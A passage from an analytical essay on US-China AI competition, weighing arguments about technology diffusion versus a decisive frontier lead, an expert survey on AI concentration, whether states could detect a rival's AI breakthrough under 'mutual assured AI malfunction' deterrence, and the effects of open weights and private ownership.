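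Some of Ding's historical cases also worried leaders at the time. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead of everyone because it trained ordinary engineers in large numbers and used machine tools throughout its industry. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States put computers to use more widely. If Ding is right, Americans who counted chip sales were watching the wrong indicator, and people who count benchmark points may be making the same mistake now. He has also argued that China is considerably better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that the usual figures therefore overstate its power.

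The opposing view is that frontier AI could be decisive by itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the first state to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, might gain an advantage from which others could not recover. Their argument relies on AI doing the research that improves AI, which would speed up progress. A follower that stayed a fixed time behind would then fall further behind in ability, since the gap in points is again speed times lag. At 14 points a year, a five-month lag is a gap of about 6 points. If progress were four times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of about 23.

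The dispute depends largely on how much people have to do before a model is useful. Ding's argument assumes that training staff and reorganizing firms is slow. A sufficiently capable AI might do some of that work itself, which electricity never could. The evidence so far is mixed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. This supports Ding's argument, because high scores did not lead to finished work without help. But the models are improving quickly, so a result from November 2026 will not hold for long.

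Cyberattack is the strongest example of how a lead of a few months in AI could matter greatly, at least until defenders have the same tools. A small team can use a model to break into a network without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. On a simulated attack that UK AISI and CAISI ran, which would take an expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, while the two best American models finished six and seven in ten. A lead of the same length would be hard to detect in manufacturing output.

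Open-weight models also limit how long a lead lasts. In the first five months of 2026, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, by next spring any country will be able to run models as good as today's best for the price of the computers, and the advantage will go to whoever makes most use of them. But that average comes from a period of steady progress, and it would be a much less useful guide if companies stopped releasing their best work or if AI began to speed up AI research.

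Foreign-policy specialists are split on a related question. In a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research institute, 46 per cent of respondents expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 54 per cent expected dozens. Only 10 per cent chose a position near the middle. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal's report on the survey, calls the second outcome "diffusion", meaning the spread of the ability to build frontier models, whereas Ding uses the word for the spread of their use. If two countries built the models and everyone used them, AI would be concentrated in the survey's terms but diffused in Ding's.

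Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, think the split reflects two forecasts. In one, better models keep needing more computing power, so only the richest developers stay at the frontier. In the other, new methods make better models cheap enough for many others to join them.

The small majority for diffusion comes from the oldest respondents. Of those aged 65 or over, 32 per cent expected concentration, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49. Excluding the oldest group, about 57 per cent expected concentration. CFR recruited the respondents from its own members and partner institutes, 84 per cent of those who gave a location lived in North America, and the survey closed a month before Kimi K3 came out. The survey is useful evidence of what the American foreign-policy establishment believes,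 but it has little weight as a forecast of who will build AI in 2035.

### Whether a rival could see it coming

A gradual shift gives a rival no obvious moment to act. From September 2024 to June 2026, thirteen American models in turn held the highest score on the Epoch index, with an average gain of 2.2 points over the previous leader. The margin of error on the newest scores is about 3 points either way. If the Chinese government had resolved to respond once the Americans went too far, it would have had to choose one of those thirteen models as the point to respond, even though most were barely distinguishable from the one before.

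*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that states can detect a rival's bid for dominance through AI in time to stop it. It describes a situation it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that saw such a bid would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Because every state knows this, none would make the attempt. The paper argues that such projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that this form of deterrence already exists in outline.

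Part of the assumption is reasonable. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, uses as much electricity as a city and is visible from space. Its construction schedule resembles that of the Great Programme, the Russian army plan whose completion date German generals feared. Frontier companies also employ thousands of people, some of whom talk to reporters, as the Axios report shows.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold replied in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals will see much less of each other's progress than the strategy requires. They can estimate a laboratory's computing power from its buildings and chips, but not what the laboratory has learned to do with that power. R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking support his argument, since their developers had far fewer resources than their American competitors. Rivals may see no outward sign of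 a breakthrough in method, and if AI then improves itself quickly, they could have very little time to respond.

DeepSeek's release is a useful but imperfect test of the argument. DeepSeek published its methods, previewed its model and released it for anyone to try, yet American markets and politicians were still surprised. A secret advance would presumably surprise them more. But investors' surprise does not show how much intelligence agencies knew. Specialists had followed DeepSeek for months, and intelligence agencies may have known even more.

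False alarms are as serious a problem as missed advances. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive advance. If it is, its opponent's intelligence service has a 90 per cent chance of noticing. If it is not, the service has a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. An alarm would then be correct only about one time in three (0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 0.32). A state that bombed a data centre on that evidence would usually have attacked an ordinary company. The United States overestimated both the Soviet Union and Japan, and twice in eighteen months American commentators took a new Chinese model as evidence that the United States had lost its lead.

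Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that a state can be deterred without certainty, since the fear that a rival might find out could be enough to restrain it. They are right that deterrence can survive some uncertainty, as it did in the Cold War. But a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI deterrence has to prevent the next step in a long series of small ones. Unless both governments agree beforehand which step is too far, each will be inclined to think that its rival's latest model has gone too far and its own has not.

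States can also respond without waiting for a clear occasion. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022, before any Chinese model came near the frontier, based on what it expected of AI, and then tightened the rules repeatedly. Gradual measures like these suit a gradual shift better than sabotage does, and they are easier to reverse than an air strike if they prove mistaken.

### Rivals that can copy each other

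CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own machines. Britain, by contrast, could count German battleships but could not obtain one to test. No earlier rivals had such direct access to each other's most advanced products, so large errors about released models are less excusable than the errors of 1904 or 1976.

The same access lets a follower learn from the leader. If the American accusations of distillation are true, the lead shrinks partly because every powerful model a company sells also helps its competitors. German steelmakers also learned from British ones, but over decades. Companies can slow the process by keeping models private, but then their rivals and much of their own government cannot see how strong they are.

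In the earlier cases the state owned the fleets and missiles that its officials counted, but the most capable AI belongs to private companies. Brandt and Segal report that 75 per cent of respondents expect such nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. Selborne could ask the Admiralty how many battleships he had, whereas an American president has to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how strong the country's AI is. Each company has reasons to sound stronger or weaker than it is.
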